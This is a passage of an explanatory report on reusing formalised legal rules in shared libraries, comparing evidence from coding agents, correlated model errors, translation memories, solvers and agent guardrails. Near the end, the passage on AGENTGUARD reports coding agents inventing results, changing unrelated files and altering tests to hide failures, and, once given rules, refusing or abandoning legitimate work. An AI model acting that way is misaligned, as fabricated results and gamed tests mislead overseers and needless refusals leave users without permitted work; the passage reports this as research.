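Correlation could be much higher for norms, because some are far easier to misread than others. Suppose all teams read nine norms out of ten correctly, but half of them misread the tenth. The average error rate is 5%, as before, yet *r* is about 0.47 even if the teams never communicate. With 100 deployments, the standard deviation would be about 15. The Medicaid renewal rule may have been one of these difficult norms.

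### Coding agents repeat the experiment

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the 1986 requirements to AI coding agents. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those then passed all of the million further tests. But two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, when about 115 would be expected if the failures were independent.

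Most of the failures came from one geometric mistake. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. If the points form a long, flat triangle, the smallest circle has the longest side as its diameter, while the circle through all three corners can be far larger. A program with this mistake could wrongly reject points that fit. The mistake appeared in all three languages, so asking an agent to use a different language gave little protection.

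Separate versions were still useful when combined. Ron and colleagues tested every group of three programs and let the majority decide. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and the highest number fell from 10,469 to 419. Voting removed the rare faults because two correct programs could outvote a faulty one. It couldn't remove the circle mistake when at least two of the three programs contained it, and the counts suggest that about 18 of the 48 programs did.

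A system can outvote an error in one version of a rule only if it runs several versions. If Glasgow's taxis use one version of Rule 152 and Leeds's vans use another, neither fleet has other versions to outvote its own mistake. Using separate versions limits how many fleets are wrong at once, but it doesn't correct the errors in any fleet.

### How separate are rules from different models?

Other experiments suggest that the choice of model matters more than the wording of the prompt. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming problems in five languages. On ordinary inputs, 65.9% of the pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than chance would predict. On extreme inputs, such as the largest permitted number, the share was 71.8%. Rules are also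 most likely to differ in unusual cases, which test suites often leave out.

Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%. That was 44% of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, the figure was only 24%. Asking a model to be creative or to reason step by step barely changed which tests its programs failed. If 100 companies all used one model to formalise a statute, they would have fewer than 100 independent versions of the rules.

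Nogueira and colleagues chose problems with precise specifications and left out those that were very easy or very hard for models, so their figures don't apply directly to laws. Most of the models they tested were also small or old by late 2026. The strongest models failed in more distinctive ways than the weaker ones, which might suggest that errors will become less correlated as models improve, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors on multiple-choice questions and CV ratings. In that study, two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer to nearly every question that both got wrong.

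*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a set of multiple-choice questions, is the closest of these tests to formalising norms. When several models got a question wrong, 87% of them on average chose the same wrong option. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, and the best single model on 90.5%. The vote included weaker models, which partly explains why it did worse than the best one. But if all 15 had been right only 75% of the time and had made independent mistakes, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time.

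For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the correct answer, so a set of separately written rules may well contain a correct one. Someone still has to identify it, and the most popular version isn't necessarily right. A smaller percentage of models may make the same mistake when formalising rules, because a multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers, while a rule can be wrong in many ways.

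*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations between the models' errors of 0.74 to 0.82, with an average of 0.77. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The models' correlations probably overstate how far they share faulty reasoning, because when an unlikely event happens, even sensible forecasters are wrong in the same direction. People who formalise a statute don't have to predict such events.

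### Does reused software contain fewer defects?

Studies of ordinary software support the claim that reused components have fewer defects. For *Measuring the Impact of Reuse on Quality and Productivity in Object-Oriented Systems*, Melo, Briand and Basili (1995) had eight teams of graduate students build similar systems for a video rental shop. The students could write their own code or take components from libraries, and an independent group of professionals tested the systems.

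| Origin of the code | Lines | Errors | Errors per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 25,642 | 157 | 6.1 |
| Reused, more than 25% changed | 15,165 | 74 | 4.9 |
| Reused, less than 25% changed | 6,685 | 10 | 1.5 |
| Reused unchanged | 25,388 | 2 | Less than 0.1 |

Reuse was most effective when nobody altered the code. The unchanged code had only two errors, so its exact error rate is uncertain, but even slightly modified code had far more errors per line. The comparison probably overstates the libraries' advantage, since they may have handled simpler tasks than the new code. Also, if a student called a sound library function incorrectly and fixed the call, the error would be counted as one in the new code.

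Industrial evidence supports the same conclusion, though the difference is smaller. *An Analysis of Errors in a Reuse-Oriented Development Environment* (Thomas, Delis and Basili, 1997) reports that at a NASA centre, components intended for reuse without changes had about a tenth of the error rate of new ones, but still enough errors to matter. The paper also notes that reuse creates new opportunities for mistakes, such as choosing a component that doesn't do what the project needs, or removing too little of the old code when adapting it. An engineer who retrieved California's signal rule for a car in Nevada would be choosing the wrong component, even though the component had no defect.

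In *Quality, productivity and economic benefits of software reuse*, Mohagheghi and Conradi (2007) reviewed eleven industrial studies published between 1994 and 2005. Five linked planned reuse to significantly fewer defects relative to code size. This is probably because developers test a component more carefully when several products depend on it, and because corrections accumulate as people use it. Extensively modified code didn't show the same benefit. Mohagheghi and Conradi warn that companies may publish their successes with reuse more often than their failures, and that none of the studies was a controlled experiment.

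The defects that remain in reused components can be more serious. Mohagheghi, Conradi and colleagues (2004) found that reused components had fewer defects for their size than other components, but a larger share of those defects had the highest severity. Fewer defects were left in the reused components after delivery, apparently because developers gave them priority. Another study in the review found that errors in unchanged code were harder to correct, probably because earlier users had already removed the easy ones and the current developers knew the code less well.

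### How much better must a shared rule be?

The model gives the highest error probability a shared rule can have without doing more harm than separate rules, assuming harm grows with the square of the number of faulty deployments. The table assumes 100 deployments and a 5% error probability for each separate rule. The correlations come from very different measurements, so they illustrate a range and don't estimate the correlation for norms.

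| Correlation between separate rules | Basis for the figure | Standard deviation | Highest acceptable error probability for a shared rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Complete independence | 2.2 | 0.3% |
| 0.02 | Fitted to Knight and Leveson's programs | 3.8 | 0.4% |
| 0.2 | Middle of the range for human forecasters | 9.9 | 1.2% |
| 0.47 | Half of all teams misread one norm in ten | 15.1 | 2.5% |
| 0.77 | Average for the three models' forecasts | 19.2 | 3.9% |

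If separate teams make nearly independent mistakes, sharing one rule is justified only if it is more than ten times as reliable as theirs. If the teams all rely on similar models, or most people misread the norm, keeping the rules separate offers little protection, and a modest improvement from better review would justify sharing. A tenfold improvement, like the one at NASA, would justify it whenever the correlation between teams' mistakes is above about 0.04.

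But the NASA components came from a narrow range of similar projects, and nobody has measured whether formalised norms improve as much with reuse. The improvement may also disappear when a rule moves to a new setting.

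## Which safeguards from translation carry over?

Translation companies use many methods to keep mistakes in a translation memory out of new documents, and most of these methods have a counterpart in a specification library. Researchers have tested only some of them, and the results are less encouraging than the methods' wide use suggests.

Rule 152 can illustrate what each method would add. Suppose a library holds only the rule's official wording and the formula (P OR C OR K) → S.

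### Comparing the surrounding text

Many tools also compare the neighbouring segments, which can help with headings like "Selecting" that have several correct translations. Phrase's *Translation Memory Match Context (TMS)* gives the example of "Project manager", which has different Czech translations for a man and a woman. According to Smartcat's *What are 101 and 102 matches*, a match scores 101% if the segment on one side is also identical and 102% if both are. Some tools also consider a segment's position in the document's structure, as RWS's *ICE match (In-context exact match)* explains. SDL's patent *In-context exact (ICE) matching* covers setting in advance how much of the context must match.

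These descriptions don't measure how many mistakes the feature prevents. Guyon, writing on a Canadian government website, gives a reason to think it will miss some. Federal websites contain at least three French translations of "corporate software", and finding the right one can mean reading paragraphs or pages of the document. For a short title, that may be more than ten times the length of the title itself. Comparing neighbours also can't reveal a translation that was wrong from the start. If the next edition of a manual repeats the sentence in the same place, the mistake returns as a 102% match.

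The method would be useless if applied literally to Rule 152, because Rules 151 and 153 are the neighbours for everyone who uses the same edition of the Highway Code, so every match would score 102%. But Rules 205 and 206, which would also make a driver slow down by the school, come more than 50 rules later. A library would have to compare the things a rule relies on, wherever they are. Suppose the Glasgow taxi fleet stored the formula and the Leeds delivery fleet wants to reuse it.

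| What the formula relies on | Glasgow taxis | Leeds vans |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of Rule 152 | Current edition | Current edition |
| Rules 205 and 206 | In the software | Not in the software |
| How the software recognises a residential street | A map of homes | A 20-mile-an-hour speed limit |
| Speed when no rule applies | A cautious default | The speed limit |

A translation tool would report a perfect match because it compares only text. Each of the other three differences could make a van drive too fast where a taxi would slow down. The library could adopt SDL's idea by requiring a review unless every line matches.

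The main difficulty is that a person would have to write this list and might not recognise every local assumption, whereas a translation tool finds the neighbouring segments automatically.

### Recording who wrote an entry and when

Translation memories can store metadata with each entry, such as its author, date, client and project. In *Translation Memories guarantee consistency*, Moorkens used metadata to trace two German translations of "drawing area". One translator created an entry with "Zeichenbereich" in December 2006, and another created an almost identical entry with "Zeichnungsbereich" in January 2009. Moorkens also recommends putting translators' comments, such as the note about "None (Color)", in the metadata.

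The maintainers of a specification library could use metadata in much the same way. If they found that one team had misread Rule 152, they could search for everything else that team had formalised. But each entry should give two dates, one for the legal text and one for the formula, because a developer may have written the formula yesterday from a five-year-old copy of the law.

Metadata that helps maintainers trace a mistake may not help users notice it. Teixeira's *Perceived vs. measured performance in the post-editing of suggestions from machine translation* describes ten professionals translating IBM software documentation from English into Spanish, in their own office and with their usual tool. They first translated a short text without suggestions, then two longer texts, each with the same mixture of exact matches, fuzzy matches and machine translation. For one of the longer texts,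 the tool showed each suggestion's source and highlighted the differences in fuzzy matches. For the other, the suggestions were already in place, with no information about them.

The table gives averages for the ten translators. Serious errors, such as misreading the English, counted as two points and minor ones as one.

| | No suggestions | Suggestions with metadata | Pre-filled suggestions without metadata |
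|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per 100 words | 391 | 207 | 214 |
| Keystrokes as a share of the final text's characters | 112% | 21% | 13% |
| Error points per 100 words | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.5 |

Suggestions nearly halved the time translators took, but metadata made almost no difference to speed or errors. Five translators made fewer errors with metadata, four made more, and one made the same number. Yet nearly all believed they had made the fewest errors with metadata.

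Teixeira acknowledges that two opposite effects could have cancelled out in this comparison, because the text without metadata was also the one with pre-filled suggestions. The high error rate without suggestions is also hard to interpret, because that text was short and always came first, as a warm-up. Guerberof's translators, by contrast, made the fewest errors when they worked from scratch.

The interviews suggest that metadata affects where people look. One translator told Teixeira that with an exact match, on a busy day, "you don't even look at it". Another changed the highlighted word in a fuzzy match without reading the rest of the sentence. Similarly, if a library highlighted the amended words in a statute, engineers might update that part of the formula and overlook an older mistake beside it.

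### Lower scores and separate memories

Some translation tools can subtract points from matches that come from a less trusted source. An identical sentence might then score 95%, which gives the translator a reason to check it. Phrase similarly lowers an exact match to 99% if certain formatting tags in the new segment don't match the stored ones.

Some sources do deserve less trust. *The First Automatic Translation Memory Cleaning Shared Task* (Barbu, Parra Escartín and colleagues, 2016) used test material mostly from MyMemory, a translation memory with almost 1.5 billion entries. Entries from translators had the fewest errors and those that people had typed into a public web page had the most, with material from existing bilingual collections and other websites in between. However, this doesn't show that a lower score makes anyone more careful. In Ford's experiment, only the professionals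 did better on fuzzy matches than on false exact ones.

Deducting points would be a poor way to handle jurisdiction. Suppose the taxi company in Las Vegas searches for a signalling rule. A California entry scores 98%, and the correct Nevada entry scores only 85% because its wording is less similar. If the library takes ten points off rules from other states, the California entry still comes first, by 88 to 85. The combined score also doesn't show why a rule lost points, since 95% could mean an identical rule from an unknown author or a trusted rule with a missing "not". It would be safer to hide rules from other jurisdictions unless the user asks for them, and to show the source's reliability separately.

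Companies can also keep separate memories for different clients or subjects. *Consistency in Translation Memory Corpora* recommends small, specialised memories, which offer fewer matches but also fewer inappropriate ones. One translator in the study blamed merged memories for giving her as many as four translations of one term. The recommendation is based on interviews, and the study didn't compare error rates in large and small memories. Autodesk, by contrast, was combining more than 40 million segments from 17 years of translation, and therefore needed to remove the outdated and faulty ones (Zwahlen, Carnal and Läubli, 2016, *Automatic TM Cleaning through MT and POS Tagging*).

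A separate library for each jurisdiction would have kept the California rule out of the Las Vegas taxis. But if taxis and delivery vans also had separate libraries, the Leeds developers might never hear that Glasgow had found a mistake in Rule 152. One library with a filter for jurisdiction would give much of the same protection while keeping corrections in one place.

### Controlled term lists

A term list gives the approved translation of each important word. Nine of Moorkens's 13 interviewees recommended managing terms this way. In the four memories, nouns accounted for a third to a half of the differences among translations of the same English text. But most translation tools already included term lists, and all four memories still contained conflicting terms. One consultant said her clients wouldn't pay for terminology work, and she would be delighted to get even 20 to 50 guaranteed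 words from them. A list also helps only if translators consult it, and Guerberof's translators often didn't.

In a specification library, the list would have to define each term as well as name it. For example, someone pushing a bicycle could count as a pedestrian or a cyclist. The classification makes no difference under the OR version of Rule 152, because either is enough, but under the AND version it could determine whether the car slows down. If two developers both named their condition "cyclist" but defined it differently, a list of approved names would hide the disagreement.

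The list would also serve a different purpose. Translators usually want one approved translation for each term, but laws often use the same term for different things, as California and Nevada do with residential districts. A library with a single definition would be consistent but wrong for one of the two states. Each definition therefore needs its own jurisdiction and legal version, as each rule does.

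### Keeping exact matches open to change

Translators can correct a faulty match only if the tool lets them edit it. Moorkens notes that they often have neither permission nor motivation to change exact matches. The translation platform Unbabel locks in-context matches unless the segment contains formatting tags or has a length limit. *AI Post-Editing in Production* (Nunziatini and Speroni, 2026) evaluates a system in which a language model revises machine translations and fuzzy matches but skips exact and in-context matches to preserve approved wording. The model would therefore not correct an old mistake in an exact match either.

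Companies lock entries partly because inconsistency is expensive. *Consistency in Translation Memory Corpora* estimates that if 5% of repeated text receives inconsistent translations, a project of 50,000 segments in 20 languages will cost over $21,000 more the next time. The chief operating officer in that study leaves exact matches unlocked, but she complained that nothing stops a new team member from replacing a good translation with one they prefer.

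A tool can also discourage changes by filling in the matches before the translator starts. Clients sometimes prefer this because the translator never gets access to the whole memory. In *Interactive Translation vs. Pre-Translation in TMs*, Wallis (2008) had four master's students at the University of Ottawa each translate one 350-word text with matches already filled in and another interactively, consulting the memory and accepting or rejecting each match.

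Wallis expected the pre-filled texts to take longer, but both methods averaged 52.5 minutes. Two students took equally long with both, one was nine minutes faster with pre-filled text, and one was nine minutes slower. Two evaluators compared each student's translations. Of their eight judgements, five favoured the interactive version (three only slightly), two favoured the pre-filled one, and one favoured neither. All four students said they would choose interactive work if a client asked them to use a translation memory. The study offers only weak evidence about quality, and Teixeira's larger experiment found no clear difference in errors.

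Pre-filling may be riskier with rules than with translations. A translator has to read a partly translated text to finish it, whereas a program can insert 200 stored rules into a car's software and run them without anyone reading them. An interactive library could show the developer both versions of Rule 152 and ask for a choice, but it would have to ask only about rules with a known dispute or a difference in context, because developers who had to approve all 200 would soon do so without reading them.

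The evidence that paying for review would help is indirect. In the pilot study *Knowledge of Provenance and its Effects on Translation Performance*, Teixeira (2011) told two translators that they would receive the full rate for every word, implying that they should check exact matches too. One translator processed exact matches at 1,895 words an hour when the tool identified them and 749 when it didn't. The other's speeds were 1,323 and 854. Full pay didn't stop them from working much faster when they saw the label. This may have been a sensible way to save time, since Teixeira had planted no errors in the exact matches. The reviewers' scores don't settle whether it was, because they favoured the labelled text for one translator and the unlabelled text for the other, and Teixeira considered the scoring unreliable.

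A specification library should also pay reviewers for confirming that a rule is right, or they will have a reason to look only for changes they can charge for. But it can't let every user edit shared rules as freely as translators edit unlocked matches. A translator's edit changes one document at first, while an edit to a shared rule could reach every system that automatically fetches the newest version. Anyone should be able to challenge a rule and use a different version locally, but changing the shared entry should need separate approval.

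### Cleaning a memory automatically

Ordinary maintenance leaves many faulty entries in translation memories. Barbu and colleagues surveyed 309 people, most of them translators. Although 81% said they actively maintained their memories, 94% said they usually encountered entries that needed correction or deletion. Researchers have therefore built programs that search for faulty entries.

Barbu (2015), in *Spotting false translation segments in translation memories*, tested programs that use clues such as the lengths of the two texts, the languages they appear to be in, and how closely the stored translation resembles a new machine translation. On 309 test entries, 82% of the entries the best program accepted were sound (its precision), and it accepted 81% of the sound entries (its recall). The same method had 94% precision and 98% recall in trials on the training data.

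The detailed counts are less impressive. The program accepted 42 of the 102 faulty entries and rejected 32 of the 207 sound ones, so it would have deleted about a tenth of the whole test set by mistake. Barbu concluded that the program wasn't good enough to clean a translation memory automatically. The exact rates are uncertain because the paper also gives the number of faulty entries as 87.

False alarms are a bigger problem when mistakes are rare. Suppose that 50 of a library's 1,000 rules are faulty and a cleaning program has the success rates implied by Barbu's counts. The program would flag about 29 faulty rules and 147 sound ones, so deleting every flagged rule would remove about five sound rules for each faulty one. But if a person reviewed the 176 flagged rules, they could find up to 58% of the mistakes while reading less than a fifth of the library.

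Accuracy also varied between languages. Barbu and colleagues ran a competition in which six teams tried to identify faulty entries. Autodesk's program had 90% precision and recall in trials on the Italian training data, and in the competition it had the best results for Italian and Spanish at separating usable entries from unusable ones. On the German test, it classified 593 of 700 entries correctly, or 85%. But 595 of the 700 were usable, so approving every entry would have been slightly more accurate. When the organisers gave usable and unusable entries equal weight, the Autodesk program scored below both of their simple baselines.

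The competition didn't test for context loss. The organisers left out texts of fewer than three words, because it was often impossible to tell what they meant. They also told the judges to accept any translation that would be right in some context. By that standard, all eleven translations of "Selecting" are correct.

Some of these clues would be useless for rules, since the AND and OR versions of Rule 152 are the same length and contain the same conditions. Today's language models could check for differences in meaning, probably much better than programs from 2015 and 2016. But a model that misread the norm in the same way as the rule's author would not flag the mistake.

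A cleaning program should also leave genuine disagreements alone. If it kept only one formula for each legal text, it might delete the AND version of Rule 152 together with the argument for it. *Consistency in Translation Memory Corpora* reports that an attempt to remove inconsistencies automatically had mixed results even for translations.

### A fuller entry for Rule 152

Together, these safeguards would turn the bare formula into something like this.

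| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Official text | The whole rule, including the word "likely", with a link to the Highway Code |
| Jurisdiction | England, Scotland and Wales |
| Legal version | The date of the wording used, and the date of the last comparison with the current Code |
| Legal force | "Should": a breach isn't in itself an offence, but a court may consider it |
| Formula | (P OR C OR K) → S |
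| Definitions assumed | What counts as a residential street, a pedestrian, a cyclist, a parked car and "slowly"; whether P, C and K mean "present" or "likely" |
| Rival reading | (P AND C AND K) → S |
| Reason for the rival | It follows the literal wording, and criminal courts resolve ambiguity in favour of the accused |
| Reason for preferring OR | The drafters presumably meant that any one hazard is enough, and a breach isn't in itself an offence |
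| Relies on | Rules 205 and 206, the speed limit, and a cautious default when no rule applies |
| Written for | Controlling a car, not judging a driver |
| Author and reviewers | Names, dates and what each person checked |

The jurisdiction would trigger a warning for a fleet in Belfast, even if the local rule had the same wording. Because of the definitions, the author would have to decide how to handle "likely". A translation memory can store two translations of one sentence, but the translator usually has to guess why they differ. Here, the Leeds developers could read the arguments for both versions before choosing one.

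The last field should show the next user what somebody checked, for example "Compared the formula with the official text on 3 March". "Approved" alone could mean only that the rule ran without an error.

The formula can run without most of these fields, so busy developers will be tempted to leave them blank. The library could reject an entry without a jurisdiction or a legal date. A blank field for rival readings is as ambiguous as the missing maximum in Kontrol's signalling rule, because it could mean that there are none or nobody looked. The form should therefore make the author choose between "none found", with the name of the person who looked, and "not checked".

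## What checks can a rule have that a translation cannot?

Most fields in the entry for Rule 152 are for people to read, but a computer can run the formula, compare it with other formulas and search for situations where it causes trouble. These checks give a specification library some safeguards that translators never had.

### Tests from the new setting

A test for a rule consists of a situation and the correct result. When a developer reuses a rule, the most useful situations come from the place where it will be used. For example, a test for a Nevada signalling rule could be a turn on a rural road after 150 feet of signalling, with "violation" as the correct result. The copied California rule returns "complies", so the test fails before any taxi reaches the road. Tests stored with the California rule would not catch this error because the copy passes all of them, so someone who has read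 Nevada's law has to write new ones.

Tests can also keep a correction from breaking cases that a rule already handles correctly. *SCOPE* (2026), a system that turns written policies into programs, shows a language model the cases that the current version got wrong and those it got right, and instructs the model not to propose a fix that would change any of the right answers. A library could go further and run every user's tests before publishing a correction, to catch a change made for Nevada that would break the rule in California.

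But the right answer isn't always obvious. Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues formalised Queensland's overtaking rules and describe an evaluation in the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2022). Participants agreed with the program about whether the driving was legal in 85% of clear cases but only 59% of borderline ones, which is not far above chance when there are two possible verdicts.

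### One age limit, two formulas

Suppose a city requires riders of rental scooters to be "18 or over". One developer writes

a ≥ 18

where a is the rider's age in whole years. Another remembers the rule as "over 18" and writes

a > 18

| Rider's age | a ≥ 18 | a > 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 18 | Allow | Refuse |
| 19 | Allow | Allow |

Tests with riders aged 12, 17, 25 and 40 would not reveal the difference. Random tests might not either. If every age from 15 to 64 is equally likely, each test has a 2% chance of using an 18-year-old, and a set of 20 tests will miss that age about two times in three.

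A solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, doesn't depend on luck. The developer asks it for an age at which one rule allows the ride and the other refuses:

(a ≥ 18 AND NOT a > 18) OR (a > 18 AND NOT a ≥ 18)

The second half can never be true, and the first half is true only when a is 18, so the solver returns 18. If it had proved that no age satisfied either half, the two formulas would give the same answer for every rider, which no number of separate tests could establish. Vernie and Grabmair used the same kind of search to find disagreements between models' versions of EU law.

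Companies already use such comparisons for rules about who may access computer systems. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, has a tool that reports whether a new set of access policies is equivalent to the old one, more permissive, less permissive or incomparable. "Over 18" is less permissive than "18 or over". A version that allowed anyone over 18, and also 17-year-olds with a driving licence, would be incomparable with "18 or over", because each allows some riders that the other refuses.

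Describing a policy's effects precisely can also help human reviewers. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) presents a tool that summarises which requests a policy allows. A language model simplifies the summary, and a formal check rejects the simplified version if it is too inaccurate. In the paper's user study, people reviewed a policy change, and the tool raised their accuracy on the hardest part of the task from 39% to 93%. Access policies are more exact than most laws, so lawyers may gain less, but none of the safeguards tested on translators produced an improvement this large.

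In *NeuroSTAR* (2026), several generators formalise the same sentence, a program finds where their formulas differ in meaning, and the generators revise the formulas until they converge. The system scored 96.4% and 100% on two strict sets of test sentences. But the researchers had first removed 48.43% of the original benchmark data because of ambiguities and inconsistencies, so these scores are weak evidence of how well the system handles ambiguous norms such as Rule 152.

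### Contradictions and rules that never apply

Rules that are sensible separately can be impossible to follow together. In *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024) search for such problems in rules written in SLEEC, a language for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements. A SLEEC rule has the form "when this happens, then do that", optionally followed by "unless" and an exception.

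In one example, a robot that helps people dress is required by one rule to open the curtains within 40 minutes. Ten minutes later, while the curtains are still closed, another rule forbids the robot to open them for the next 30 minutes. The ban covers all the time that remains, so the robot must break one of the rules. Testing either rule alone would not reveal the conflict.

The researchers tried their tool on nine systems, including a care robot, a hospital triage system and a self-driving car. Eight people, among them a lawyer, an ethicist and three engineers, had written 233 rules for these systems and checked them by hand. The tool took less than a minute per system and found 20 conflicts that arose only in particular situations. Each conflict involved two or three rules and depended on two or three of the 20 to 33 conditions the system measured, which helps explain why the eight had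 missed them.

It also found eight redundant rules, which other rules already implied. Redundancy does no harm at first, but a maintainer may later update one rule and forget the other. In two cases the rules were so strict that a system couldn't do its job, and in 38 they allowed behaviour that someone had listed as a concern. The abstract reports 62 problems in total, but the detailed counts add up to 68.

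Judging the last group took discussion, for example about whether it was bad that patients could disconnect their health sensors. The tool can show that the rules permit this, but only if somebody thinks to ask. The people who wrote the rules and judged the results did not develop the tool, but they were co-authors of the paper.

A related search finds rules that can never apply. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) describes these as rules that always lead to a violation when triggered. Feng and colleagues found none, probably because of the earlier manual review, but copying could make such problems more common. If the scooter company imports a rule that riders aged 16 and 17 must wear helmets into a city with a minimum age of 18, no lawful ride will trigger it. The unused rule is harmless, but it suggests that the whole collection came from a city with a lower age limit and that its other rules need checking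 too.

The order of these searches matters. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) explains that an unresolved contradiction can make a useful rule look redundant by making every situation in which the rule applies impossible. A maintainer who deletes apparently redundant rules before fixing contradictions could remove one that the system will need afterward.

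### Testing assumptions when a rule is imported

The comparison of the two scooter rules assumed that ages are whole numbers. If a system stores exact ages, a rider aged 18 years and three months is recorded as 18.25, and "a > 18" allows the ride. The two formulas then disagree only when the rider is exactly 18, instead of for a whole year. A stored rule therefore needs a declaration of what its data mean, which a program can check against the new system.

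*FAOPs* (Shanghooshabad, 2026) proposes something similar for the procedures that AI agents follow in banks and other organisations. Each component declares the information it reads, the information it returns and the tools it uses. Before anything runs, a compiler checks that earlier steps supply all the information each component reads, and in the right type. All components share a vocabulary, so one can't use the name "client_id" where another uses "id_client". Each shared procedure has a single definition. When it changes, a registry lists every workflow that depends on it so that people can review the change before adopting it. Like versioned references, this list shows who needs to hear about a correction.

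This kind of check is better at catching a Nevada rule copied to California than a California rule copied to Nevada. Nevada's signalling rule depends on whether the road is in a business or residential district. If a company imported it into a system without that information, the check would fail and the developers would notice. But California's rule needs only the signalling distance, which every car in Nevada can supply, so the check would pass. To stop that import, the rule would also have to include a statement that it applies only in California.

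Shanghooshabad demonstrates the proposal on an invented workflow for issuing bank statements. The example shows how the checks work but not how many mistakes they would prevent.

A fixed format can make a rule's conditions and exceptions harder to overlook. In *AGENTGUARD*, Dai and Wang (2026) turn records of coding agents' past mistakes into rules with five fields. The table simplifies their example and shows how Nevada's signalling rule might look in the same format.

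| Field | Coding agent | Car in Nevada |
|---|---|---|
| When | The task is to fix a program, and a test exposes the bug | The car is about to turn, and this may affect another vehicle |
| DoNot | Change the test to hide the failure | Turn before signalling continuously for 300 feet |
| Unless | The task is to correct the test | The road is in a business or residential district, where 100 feet is enough |
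| Instead | Fix the program and run the test again | Signal earlier or take a later turn |
| ApplyAt | While changing and checking the program | While planning and approaching the turn |

Dai and Wang also restrict how rules can be merged. A general rule may replace a specific one only if it covers the same cases, forbids no additional legitimate behaviour and keeps the exceptions. By that standard, nobody could merge the California and Nevada rules into "signal for 100 feet".

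Researchers condensed 461 recorded failures into 15 rules and tested them on 100 other tasks, each containing a step designed to provoke a mistake. Claude Code behaved abnormally, for example by inventing a result or changing unrelated files, in 69.0% of runs without the rules and 26.7% with them. Fully successful runs rose from 21.7% to 35.0%, but the agent also refused or abandoned legitimate work in 19.3% of runs, which it never did without the rules. The reviewers could tell which runs used the rules, and the experiment didn't compare this format with plain prose, so the format may account for little of the improvement.

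These rules are only instructions, and the agent can ignore them. Amazon's AgentCore service enforces its rules outside the model. According to AWS, a gateway between the agent and its tools blocks every action that no policy allows. Enforcement makes a correct rule more reliable, but it also prevents the agent from disregarding a faulty one.

### Waiting for enough evidence

A rule in use also builds up a record of right and wrong decisions. A system can use that record to decide when to trust the rule, as long as it doesn't treat a short record as proof that the rule is reliable.

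Kim, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *LiSA*, apply this idea to a guardrail, a model that allows or refuses an agent's actions. When users report wrong decisions, a stronger model turns the reports into broad rules in plain language. One such rule might be that even people in confidential professions may share public information. For each broad rule, the system counts the cases that support it, s, and the cases that contradict it, c. Its confidence in the rule is

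confidence = the 5% quantile of Beta(1 + s, 1 + c)

The Beta distribution shows how plausible each possible accuracy is, given the record and an initial assumption that all accuracies are equally likely. The 5% quantile is a cautious estimate because there is a 95% probability that the rule's true accuracy is higher. By default, the guardrail uses a broad rule only if this estimate is at least 0.55.

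For a rule without contradictions, the formula simplifies to 0.05 to the power of 1/(s + 1). After four supporting cases, the confidence is

0.05^(1/5) = 0.549

and the system holds the rule back. After a fifth, it is

0.05^(1/6) = 0.607

and the rule comes into use. Its simple success rate is 100% both times. A rule with seven supporting cases and one contradiction also passes, at about 0.57, although its success rate is lower than that of the rule with four out of four.

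Kim and colleagues simulated several days of use on three sets of privacy and safety decisions and measured performance with F1, on which a perfect score is 1. When the reported answers were accurate, the confidence test made little difference, and the average was 0.962 with it and 0.959 without it. When the researchers reversed 20% of the reported answers at random, the average was 0.917 with the test, 0.883 when the system used the simple success rate instead, and 0.854 when it used every rule it retrieved. The guardrail scored 0.818 without any memory.

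Random errors are easier to handle than a shared misunderstanding, because users who all misread a norm would keep supporting the wrong rule. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real reports could be systematically wrong. A rule can also build a good record on unrepresentative cases. After five legal turns in built-up parts of Las Vegas, the California signalling rule would have a confidence of 0.607 and no contradictions, and the system could then apply it on a country road.

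The system partly remedies this by writing narrower rules where similar cases have different right answers, and giving them to the guardrail with the evidence for and against them. Without these local rules, the average fell from 0.962 to 0.931. But the system can write a local rule for rural turns only after somebody reports a mistake on one of those turns.

When the system rebuilds its memory, a broad rule keeps its track record only if its wording stays the same. A specification library should be at least as strict, and start a new record when a rule moves to another jurisdiction. Otherwise, a thousand correct decisions in Los Angeles would make the rule look well tested in Las Vegas before anyone had used it there.

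### Passing every check and still being wrong

Suppose the developer who misread the scooter rule also writes its tests. One test checks that the program refuses an 18-year-old, and "a > 18" passes. The rule also passes every other check, since it contradicts no other rule, applies to many riders and declares its data correctly. But the company still turns away 18-year-olds, whom the city allows to ride.

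A mathematical proof doesn't solve this. In *interwhen* (2026), a language model writes a formal specification of a policy, then a program that checks compliance and a proof that the program matches the specification. A computer can verify the proof, but a person still has to confirm that the specification matches the policy's text. *LEANGUARD* (2026) uses proved checks to decide whether an agent may use a tool, but its guarantees also hold only relative to its formal specification and the information it receives. According to *Stratified abstraction of access control policies*, a paper on Amazon's cloud services, this difficulty is as old as formal methods.

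Automatic test generation can repeat the author's mistake. *Inverting the Shield* (2026) produces safety tests from written policies, and one step puts the policy's conditions into logical form. If that step turned "18 or over" into "a > 18", the tests based on it would pass a program that wrongly refuses 18-year-olds. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) recommends going back to the text to check that every requirement has a formal rule and that the text justifies every formal rule. The second check could catch the scooter mistake, but only if whoever performs it reads "18 or over" correctly.

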